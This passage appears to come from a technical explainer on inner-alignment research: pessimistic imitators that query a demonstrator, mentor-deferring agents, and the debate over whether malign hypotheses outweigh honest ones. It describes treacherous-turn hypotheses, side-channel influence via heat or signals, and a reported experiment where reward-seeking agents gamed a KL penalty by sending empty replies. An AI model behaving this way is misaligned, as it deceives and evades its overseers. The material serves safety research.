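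The answer to a query changes the weights. If the demonstrator goes right, C's share rises from 0.1 to 0.47. If the demonstrator happens to go left, C's share falls to about 0.024, which is below α, and the imitator stops using C, the true hypothesis. It will use C again only if later answers raise C's share, and it gets answers only when A and B disagree. One unlucky answer can therefore do lasting damage when α is close to the true hypothesis's weight. With α = 0.01, the imitator would have kept using C even after the demonstrator went left.

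The 980-bit malign program from the earlier example is easier to handle. Both programs assign probability one to their forecasts, so if α is below about one in a million, each action has a minimum probability of zero at step T and the imitator is certain to query. The answer eliminates the malign program.

### Limits on queries and on error

Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems. Below, w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| is the number of possible actions.

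Theorem 1 limits querying. The expected sum of θ³ over the whole infinite run is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Since this is finite, the query probability θ must tend to zero, but the number of queries can still be infinite. If θ at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

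The proof begins with ordinary sequence prediction, in which the predictor sees every outcome, and shows that a weighted mixture of the n heaviest hypotheses has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. A single hypothesis with a fraction α of the mixture's weight can't be far from the truth unless the mixture is too, and this step multiplies the bound by about 1/α². Summing over up to 1/α kept hypotheses multiplies it by another 1/α. An imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ, so the bound on squared disagreement covers only a θ-sized share of the steps, which turns the square into a cube.

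The learner's bound depends on 1/w, while the full Bayesian mixture's bound depends only on log(1/w). Dependence on 1/w is typical of predictors that follow the hypotheses with the most weight, and Christiano's hard case is an example.

Theorem 2 addresses the danger in the worked example, that the true policy is dropped. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays among the kept hypotheses forever. The proof shows that the expected value of the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight never rises. In the example this inverse starts at 10. It falls to 2.125 if the demonstrator goes right, which has probability 0.8, and jumps to 41.5 if the demonstrator goes left, so its expected value is still exactly 10. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w and doesn't grow on average has probability at most α/w of ever reaching 1/α, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-ten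 chance of ever multiplying a stake by ten.

This argument doesn't depend on what the other hypotheses contain. In the comments on the post, one reader imagined deceptive hypotheses that cooperate by mimicking the truth until they have pushed it out of the top set, then defect together. But mimicking the truth doesn't change their weight relative to it. Cohen replied that the truth is never pushed out if α is low enough, and that if α is too high, pushing it out won't take very long.

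Let E be the event that the truth always stays in the top set. Theorem 3 shows that, given E and α < w, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, and the expected sum of the cubed distances between them is at most the bound from Theorem 1 divided by 1 − α/w. This follows almost immediately because, under E, every minimum is at most the true probability, and the shortfalls sum to θ.

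Convergence in the long run doesn't rule out one early mistake that changes everything afterwards. Theorem 4 therefore compares whole courses of events. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer of the imitator could expect to gather that the demonstrator was not the one acting. Over the first t steps, given E, this is at most

α⁻¹ × |A|^(1/3) × (24/w + 12)^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

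The evidence per step tends to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. When a commenter asked how much training data would bring the divergence below a chosen level, Cohen answered that no amount would bring his bound close to zero.

### Why a treacherous turn stays unlikely

Theorem 5, which Cohen and colleagues call "Preserving Unlikeliness", is the result that bears most directly on malign hypotheses. Take any event B that may or may not happen in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Let s stand for the limit in Theorem 1. The probability that B happens while the imitator is running, and that the truth has stayed in the top set, is at most

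t²s / (ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3) / 3))³.

As p falls towards zero, so does this bound, though only about as fast as 1 over the cube of ln(1/p).

The theorem applies to any event B, so nobody has to define danger to use it. B could be "agents inside a hypothesis use the imitator's output to take control of the company". If a human sales representative would almost never cause that, the theorem limits the chance that the imitator does. The usual guarantees, which assume a fixed limit on the loss from any single mistake, can't provide this. Cohen and colleagues argue that some events may be very improbable because people work hard to prevent them. A rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should therefore worry us far more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

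Because the imitator takes the minimum, under E it never picks an action by itself with more than the action's true probability, and a false prediction by a malign hypothesis cannot increase this probability. Agents inside the hypothesis can still force queries, which hand the choice back to the demonstrator and add θ times the true probability. The total probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times its probability under the demonstrator. In the worked example, the ratio for going left was 0.34/0.2 = 1.7, exactly at this limit.

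If the demonstrator would never cause B, then p = 0, so (1 + θ)p = 0. B can then happen only if the true model drops out, so its probability is at most α/w. I find this the most useful consequence of the analysis, because the bound doesn't involve the enormous quantity s.

Cohen described what an agent in a malign hypothesis can still try, which is to lower the probability of one action the demonstrator might take so that another such action becomes more likely. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two suppliers by tossing a coin, and a malign hypothesis puts the first at 60 per cent. The minimum probabilities are then 50 and 40 per cent, so the imitator queries the demonstrator 10 per cent of the time, and the first supplier ends up with 55 per cent of the orders. Each query lowers the malign hypothesis's weight a little on average. If it began with a lead of 2²⁰ to one over the true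 hypothesis, it would lose that lead after about 680 queries, spread over some 6,800 steps, and it would go on influencing the minimum until its share of the weight fell below α. So the agents can bias a random choice for a long time, but they can't make the imitator choose a supplier the demonstrator would never use.

When every hypothesis is deterministic, even this bias disappears. θ is 0 if all the hypotheses in the top set agree, and otherwise it is 1 and the demonstrator decides. As long as the truth is in the top set, the imitator then acts exactly as the demonstrator would.

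### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a small simulation. The demonstrator works for an expensive travel agency and has three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she sends a colleague four yes-or-no answers. These say whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She varies her answers at random because clients like variety. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

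Each of the twelve features has three possible values, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses, including the true one. At each step, the first client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise nobody asks, so every hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator does nothing, and the imitator has no reason to query.

Each client keeps track of the recommendations and quits if some other combination of probabilities explains them more than 100 times better than the right combination does. A client who always wants a Michelin star will quit after a single "no". Clients hardly ever quit when the demonstrator makes all the choices herself.

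Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It queried the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, or on about 1.5 per cent of steps, and no client quit in any run. But only three steps in eight bring a request, so it is fairer to say that the demonstrator handled about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 requests.

The paper shows the state of one run after 1,000 steps. For the second client, the leading hypothesis gives the answer "no, yes, no, yes" a probability of 0.222. Because α is so small, the imitator also keeps a hypothesis that is about four million times less likely than the leader and gives this answer a probability of only 0.111. The imitator therefore gives the answer without asking the demonstrator with probability 0.111. The weights shown for that step imply that it would still pass about 63 per cent of this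 client's requests to the demonstrator.

Theorem 1 also applies to this case. There are 17 actions (sixteen combinations of answers, plus doing nothing). If the prior is uniform, w is 1/531,441, and the limit on the summed cubes of the query probabilities comes to

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The cube of a probability is never larger than the probability itself, so an average of about 487 queries means the true sum over the run was at most about 487. The limit is therefore too high by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷. It also places no real restriction on a run of this length, because the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768.

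The later theorems have the same problem. Each step can at most double the probability of a bad event, so even without any learning theory, that probability is at most 2ᵗ times the demonstrator's after t steps. With these figures, Theorem 5 improves on that limit only after about 6 × 10⁵⁰ steps, whereas one step every nanosecond since the Big Bang would total about 4 × 10²⁶.

Part of the gap arises because the theorem covers every list of hypotheses with the same w and α, including Christiano's hard case. The travel agency's list is easy because each answer gives evidence about four features at once and counts against a large fraction of the hypotheses. The steps of the proof also loosen the bound considerably. When θ is 1, the demonstrator makes the choice, so the action has exactly the right probability, but the proof of Theorem 5 still allows for a doubling at that step.

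Christiano had asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, where ε is a small margin unrelated to the malign weight. Cohen thought the method could achieve this but hadn't proved it. His closest bound contained a constant of around 40 and depended on the prior weight of the truth. He was 75 per cent confident that this was a weakness of the proof, not of the algorithm.

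The experiment's results on queries are encouraging, but it doesn't test treachery. Each of the 531,441 hypotheses has fixed probabilities, so none behaves well for a thousand steps and then changes. If the list included such hypotheses, the imitator would need further queries whenever one of them deviated, no matter how late in the run.

### Choosing α

Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. In the travel agency example, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that the true policy ever drops out is below one in 180 million. But w was known in that example because somebody had written down the list. For a real demonstrator, the programmers would have to estimate the weight of a policy they can't describe. Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on this, saying that the answer depends on the prior.

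A reader's example in the comments shows the effect of an overestimate. There are 10¹⁰ hypotheses with equal weight, one of which is true. The others model agents with goals of their own, who expect the demonstrator to smash the machine with a hammer if it misbehaves. These hypotheses predict correctly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all predict the same action, which kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻⁴ the imitator keeps 10,000 hypotheses, chosen arbitrarily because the weights are tied, so the truth has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it is excluded, the remaining hypotheses agree, and the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking. The dead demonstrator does nothing in response to later queries, so the imitator eventually learns to do nothing.

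With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every hypothesis stays in the set, the true one disagrees with the others, and the learner queries in time. Theorem 2 likewise guarantees nothing when α = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻¹⁰, because its lower bound, 1 − α/w, is then about −10⁶. For the theorem to guarantee that the true hypothesis stays in the set with a probability of 99.9 per cent, α must be at most 10⁻¹³.

Setting α too low is safe, but each tenfold reduction raises the limit in Theorem 1 a thousandfold and may require the imitator to consult ten times as many hypotheses at every step. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the imitator could have to consult more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, far too many for any computer.

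Kosoy's threshold vote also needs a limit on the weight of malign hypotheses, but the imitator needs only an estimate of w. Cohen saw this as an advantage over designs that also require some knowledge of how likely a human is to take an unsafe action. As a result, though, the theorems' guarantees don't improve if malign hypotheses happen to be rare.

### An environment that ignores who acted

Theorems 4 and 5 also assume what the paper calls fairness. An environment is fair if its response doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the current action or any earlier one. The demonstrator's policy must be fair too, so it may depend on what has happened but not on who caused it. Cohen and colleagues argue that without fairness it is unclear what imitation would achieve, since events can't unfold the same way if the environment responds differently to the imitator.

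The condition is easy to break in practice. Clients may write differently once they learn that a machine answers most of their emails. A query may take ten minutes, during which a customer gives up. A demonstrator who has answered hundreds of questions may read the next one less carefully than the early ones, which is enough to make the policy depend on the query record. Theorems 1 to 3 hold in all these cases, so the imitator still converges to the demonstrator step by step. But the comparison between the world with the imitator and the world without it is no longer valid, so the limit on catastrophes no longer holds.

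A commenter pointed out an attack that the paper's model does not cover. Agents inside a hypothesis might influence the world through side effects of running it on a physical machine, such as heat or electrical signals, instead of through its predictions. In the paper's formalism, the environment receives only actions and the record of who chose them, so the paper's theorems cannot limit these side effects. The commenter's best suggestion was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that the limitation was worth noting.

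### The fourth power of 1/w

Because α must be less than w, the factor α⁻³ in Theorem 1 is at least w⁻³, and the remaining factor contributes another 1/w. The bound on querying therefore grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Each extra bit in the description of the demonstrator multiplies the bound by 16, and for a 1,000-bit demonstrator it is above 10¹²⁰⁰.

Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and informally suggest a way to reduce it. The demonstrator would act alone for the first N steps, and the resulting posterior would become the new prior. The true hypothesis's weight would grow exponentially during those steps as long as each answer contradicted a large share of the hypotheses, so a thousand informative answers could make up for a prior deficit of a thousand bits. They concede that the weight barely grows in cases like Christiano's, where each answer rules out a single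 hypothesis.

Pre-training would not remove malign hypotheses that are still predicting perfectly, and these would limit the truth's weight to roughly δ/ε, the ratio of its prior weight to theirs. If malign hypotheses outweigh the truth by 2²⁰ to one, pre-training can raise the truth's starting weight to at most about 2⁻²⁰. With two actions and α a thousand times lower than that weight, Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 6 × 10³⁴. Kosoy's bound for the same ratio was about two million queries, though it covers only deterministic humans.

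Cohen and colleagues did not know whether a better rate was possible, with or without extra assumptions, and called the question "a ripe area for research". They described their route to the α⁻³ rate as circuitous and the only one they found. They also left open what happens when no hypothesis is exactly right, which they regarded as the realistic case for many demonstrators. They guessed that if the closest hypothesis on the list rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either.

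### Later work

Later research on imitation with queries mostly assumes environments that restart, so it doesn't tighten these bounds. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the number of expert queries over repeated episodes of fixed length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves lower bounds for learners that choose when to query the expert, and counts queries in episodes.

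Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a new use for the pessimistic imitator but did not improve its constants. Developers often restrain a reward-seeking system by penalizing it for deviating from a trusted policy, which in practice is a model that imitates people. The penalty is weak if that model is an ordinary Bayesian mixture. For every hypothesis about the humans, the mixture also contains a twin that behaves identically until some easily described event first happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the twin's program is d bits longer, its weight stays at least 2⁻ᵈ times the original's until the event, because the two make the same predictions up to then. The system can wait for such an event and then pursue reward at a total penalty of only about d bits, even if no human would have acted that way.

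In a pessimistic imitator, a twin can only lower an action's probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that, in theory, using this imitator as the trusted policy would avoid the problem. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They couldn't test it because the exact imitator requires far too much computation and nobody yet has a good approximation.

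Consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also uses the minimum rule, in this case to combine a few existing AI models. A sampler draws a candidate output from one of k models chosen at random and accepts it with a probability that is high only if several models could plausibly have produced it. After R rejections it abstains. The user states how many models, s, are safe, but need not say which. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined.

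With s = 1 and R = 1, the sampler outputs each candidate with a probability equal to the lowest that any model assigns it, and abstains with the remaining probability. The imitator divides probability between acting and querying in the same way. In the three-hypothesis example, the sampler would abstain with probability 0.7. Allowing five attempts would lower this to about 0.17 but raise the limit on risk to five times that of the safest model. The sampler needs a safe model, which is a much weaker requirement than the imitator's need for a true one. But the sampler has no weights to update, so disagreeing with the other models doesn't reduce a model's influence, and with s = 1 a single adversarial model can make the sampler abstain every time.

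## Agents that defer to a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

An imitator can at best match the person it imitates. An agent that learns from rewards could do better, but such agents usually learn by trying every action and repeating those that yield high rewards, which only works if later success can make up for any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and it doesn't know in advance which is which. It may miss Heaven if it avoids untried actions, or end up in Hell if it tries them.

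One remedy is to give the agent a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that chooses actions when the agent defers. The agent can then learn what to do in a dangerous situation without trying the alternatives.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* has world-models as its hypotheses. A world-model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on the whole history and the action the agent is about to take. At each step the agent does four things:

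1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a fraction β of the total, for example 95 per cent.
2. It values each plan at the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the best worst case.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and works out how much reward that mentor would collect in that world.
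4. If the mentor's figure beats the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if even the best plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own plan eventually earns at least as much future reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They give no rate for either result, and traps like Hell make finite bounds on lost reward impossible in general environments. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already done irreversible damage would still meet this standard as long as the mentor could do no better from there.

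A separate theorem covers the wrecking. Take any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the next action. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c depends on how hard E is to describe. Either the mentor causes E or it never happens. Nobody has to write down a list of disasters, because the theorem holds for any E of this kind.

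The proof uses a twin of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until E first happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's set includes the twin, so any plan that starts by causing E has a worst case of zero. The agent then prefers any plan with a positive worst case, and defers to the mentor if there is none. The twin therefore keeps the agent from causing E, unlike the twins of a human model in the previous section, which were dangerous because they started chasing reward after some new event.

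If the true world-model is 1,000 bits long and a detector for E adds 100 bits, then w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a 99 per cent guarantee needs 1 − β to be at most a hundredth of 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰. As with the imitator, letting the mentor act alone for the first N steps could raise w, but it would not raise c, because the twin predicts those steps equally well. Even with w close to 1, 1 − β would have to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³³.

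As long as the agent's set of world-models includes the true one, the agent never overestimates a plan's value, so a malign model can't attract it to a plan by exaggerating the benefits. But a malign model can predict ruin for every plan except one, which gives it some influence over which plan the agent chooses from those the true model also rates as acceptable.

The guarantee holds only if the true world-model and its twins are on the list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by listing every world-model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, so the theorem only covers events that a program can recognise within those limits. The mentor must also be someone who would not cause E, and real rewards must stay above some positive minimum. This minimum lets the agent discard a twin that predicts ruin once a harmless event happens, such as "step one million arrives". When that step comes,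 every action makes the event happen, so the agent defers. The mentor acts, a positive reward arrives, and the agent drops the twin. If real rewards could be zero, the twin might survive and keep making the agent defer.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves unprecedented events to its mentor, including good ones such as the first cure for a disease as well as disasters. Cohen and Hutter call the agent tractable only when its list of world-models is very simple.

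### How often an agent must ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian weights over worlds because they are so hard to compute. In each of T rounds, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run minus its own. The aim is for this regret to shrink to zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

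If situations were unrelated, the agent could learn nothing about one from the mentor's answer in another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization, meaning that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

They prove that this isn't enough. In the worst case, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the regret tends to 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their construction places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. An answer in one section gives no information about the others.

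For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 31,623 sections, with L = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 96 per cent of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 484,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average disaster risk of one in 126,000. Together, these risks leave the agent with about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. With a hundred million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance falls to about four in a million.

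Better results are possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that sees every correct answer. A finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations the class can label in every possible way, is also enough if the adversary can't concentrate the situations too narrowly. In the construction above, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

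The algorithm for this case keeps a weighted vote over the policies in the class and updates it by querying the mentor at random times. Before acting on the vote, it checks whether the mentor chose the same action in a past situation within a set distance of the current one. If not, it queries the mentor. The vote limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how harmful each one can be.

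Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions over T rounds grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. A million rounds would require about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. For n = 10, cutting the regret tenfold requires a run 10²¹ times as long.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions change the situations it later faces, with no resets. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can under similar assumptions, with both lost reward and questions growing like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, that gives about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. The paper measures lost reward against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell is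 still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it. The proof bounds this loss by T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. Roughly, a mistake can put the agent in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and it can then lose at most one unit of reward in each remaining round.

Plaut and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, which requires the number of situations and hypotheses to be finite. With these restrictions, Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre mentor and approach the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

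The distance check also restrains a malign policy that wins the vote, because the agent will carry out the policy's choice only if the mentor has already made the same choice in a similar situation. The method does not require estimates of ε or δ, the weights that Kosoy's threshold vote needs. But the theorem does not cover a class containing every program, which has infinite VC dimension because its programs can label any finite set of situations in any way.

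The check also depends on how well the agent measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look alike, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the measure has to treat them as very different. Agents in a malign hypothesis would look for situations like this, which seem ordinary but are not. The 2025 paper assumes that the agent computes distances perfectly, and compares this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, "a major open problem".

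### Staying close to an imitator

Developers can also restrain a reward-seeking agent by penalizing its KL divergence from a base model that only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that this can fail when the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator.

Part of the trouble is that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a person, without the agent being close to the person. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, and an imitator with limited data gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button.

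More training data helps little, because the penalty for switching to reward-seeking after a new event depends on the length of the event's description, not on how much data the imitator has seen. More data does use up the simplest new events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

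They also ran an experiment in 2024 in which the agent played a teacher in a chat and the language model Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive a second model judged the student's replies to be. Mixtral also served as the base model, and the agent's total divergence from it was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model would do once in 22,000 times.

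The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty replies, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and a silent teacher tended to get silent students. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few replies, after which staying silent added little. The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit more replies into the conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. When they made conversations longer without raising the limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base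 model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 89 per cent of pairs, and better than the 10-nat agents' in 85 per cent.

This is evidence that a small budget can produce a lasting switch to simple behaviour, but it doesn't test the whole theory, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theory concerns behaviour that is simple because a short program can find it by searching for reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian predictor. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

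The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base model. As long as the true model of the human stays above the threshold α, any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the human and cannot take an action the human would never take. But within the same 10-nat limit, the agent can still take with probability 1 an action that the human takes once in 22,000 times.

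The agent must also be allowed to refuse to act. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, the imitator's probabilities added up to only 0.3. An agent that had to act there would use at least 1.2 nats of its budget on that one step, and eight such steps would nearly exhaust a budget of 10. Cohen and colleagues would rather it asked a human at those points. They accept that the method could limit how far a system surpasses people. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to approximate the imitator with a handful of models unless there is a strong argument that those models cover every relevant hypothesis.

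### Whether asking is safe

Every design so far treats a request for help as the safe option. Kosoy explicitly assumes this for the threshold vote. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether all the aligned systems might stop at the same time.

The designs in this section make it more likely that many systems will ask for help at once. The pessimistic agent defers when every plan would cause something new, and the learner of Plaut and colleagues asks when a situation is unlike earlier ones. Systems with similar training will tend to find the same events new, so they would stop together on, say, the first day of a war, when people have the least time to answer. Suppose a million systems each ask one question a year, and a hundred people each answer one a minute. Answering would take each person less than half an hour a day if the questions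 arrived evenly, but about a week of nonstop work if they all arrived at once.

Identical copies of a predictor contain the same hypotheses, so one malign hypothesis can dissent in every copy at the same moment and make them all stop to ask the mentor. Agents in that hypothesis might want this to happen. Each copy will drop the hypothesis after hearing the answer, but by then they will all have stopped. If we follow Kosoy's suggestion of starting with a single research project, early pauses would do little harm, because research can usually wait. The project would still have to work out what later systems should do while they wait for an answer.

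Kosoy's distinction between the user acting and the AI acting matters here too. A bank might approve a payment when a person clicks a button but freeze the account when software does. Each time an imitator asks, the person clicks, the payment goes through, and the imitator learns that clicking is right. Asking more often will never reveal the freeze, because the person then clicks instead of the software. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda exclude such cases with their fairness assumption. The pessimistic agent's world-models exclude them too, because the history they take as input records actions, observations and rewards but not who chose the actions.

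A mentor can also take over too late. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices are biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability one when the agent is running. Yet the theorem about unprecedented events implies that, for β close enough to 1, the agent almost never causes E itself. Both results can hold only if the final heads usually comes from the mentor's own toss, after the agent's choices have built up the evidence.

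So the mentor has to avoid disaster in every situation the agent might hand over, not only in those the mentor would reach when acting alone. For example, a driver who never crashes may still crash after taking the wheel halfway through a skid.

Cohen and Hutter mention a different risk for designs in which the mentor watches and steps in. The mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor to carry out by accident. In their own design, the mentor only has to choose actions, not judge the agent's plans. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure the agent against its mentor, so their guarantee offers little safety if the mentor is careless. They argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such mentor, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

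Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that capable mentors can be costly or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that can decline to act but has nobody to ask. Declining can safely replace asking a mentor only where doing nothing does no harm, which rules out a car on a motorway. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Plaut's agent can keep its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. But if every situation is far from anything the agent has seen, it has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking, and no algorithm can keep regret growing that slowly.

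## Whether malign hypotheses outweigh the true one

Kosoy's threshold vote needs a number of queries proportional to ε/δ, where ε is the total weight of the malign hypotheses and δ is the weight of the true one. The same ratio matters for the pessimistic imitator, because pre-training cannot raise the true hypothesis's weight above about δ/ε. The practical value of both designs therefore depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured. Christiano, Cohen and Kosoy debated its size in early 2021 in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, joined them in debating whether malign hypotheses could cooperate.

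If the shortest malign program is g bits shorter than the true one, the ratio ε/δ is at least 2ᵍ. The following figures show Kosoy's limit of 2ε/δ queries when the ratio is exactly 2ᵍ, leaving aside the early halving phase. The last column assumes a thousand people who each answer one query a minute, day and night.

| Gap g, in bits | Queries, at most | Time for a thousand people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 2 minutes |
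| 20 | 2.1 million | 35 hours |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 4 years |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 4,200 years |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ years |

Somewhere between 20 and 40 bits the method goes from cheap to hopeless.

### A hundred bits in a trillion

Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, did too. He reasoned that if a good model of a human takes a trillion bits, then 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he would be surprised if the shortest honest model and the shortest malign one were that close in length. Even a 0.01 per cent difference would be 100 million bits.

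He allowed one exception, a model that separates cleanly into skills and values. Nearly all of the trillion bits would then describe how to predict people, and both models would share those bits. The models would differ only in a short passage specifying what the predictions are for, so their lengths could differ by no more than the length of that passage.

The argument from proportion shows that the gap in length is probably large, but not which program is shorter. Two programs of a trillion bits each could easily differ by 100 bits with the honest one shorter, and then ε/δ could be tiny. Christiano needs a further reason to think that the malign program is shorter, and Cohen thought it was longer.

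### The subroutine argument

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model has fewer bits than the malign one. A malign hypothesis has to work out the truth to predict well, and also decide when and how to lie. The part that works out the truth should therefore be a simpler hypothesis by itself than the whole.

This differs from the objection that deception needs extra code. Cohen can accept Xu's answer to that objection, because he only needs the malign program to contain an honest predictor.

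Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that generates it. A table of the first million digits of pi takes about 400 kilobytes to store, but a program of a few hundred bytes can compute the table and then read digits from it. Christiano's own example was a hypothesis that simulates a human directly. Because a description of a human can be compressed, there is a shorter hypothesis of the form "run program X, treat its output as a program, and run that". The direct simulation is then a subroutine of this shorter hypothesis.

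The pi example also suggests a response for Cohen. The short program that computes the table is honest too, so if a malign hypothesis compresses the human in some clever way, an honest hypothesis could use the same trick. Christiano thought the whole dispute depended on this step. If it always worked, he said, nobody would need a special defence, because the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would be honest. Cohen answered that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. Demski similarly argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that if people knew how to separate out the part of a hypothesis that models the world correctly, they could use the simplest hypothesis that fits, but nobody knows how.

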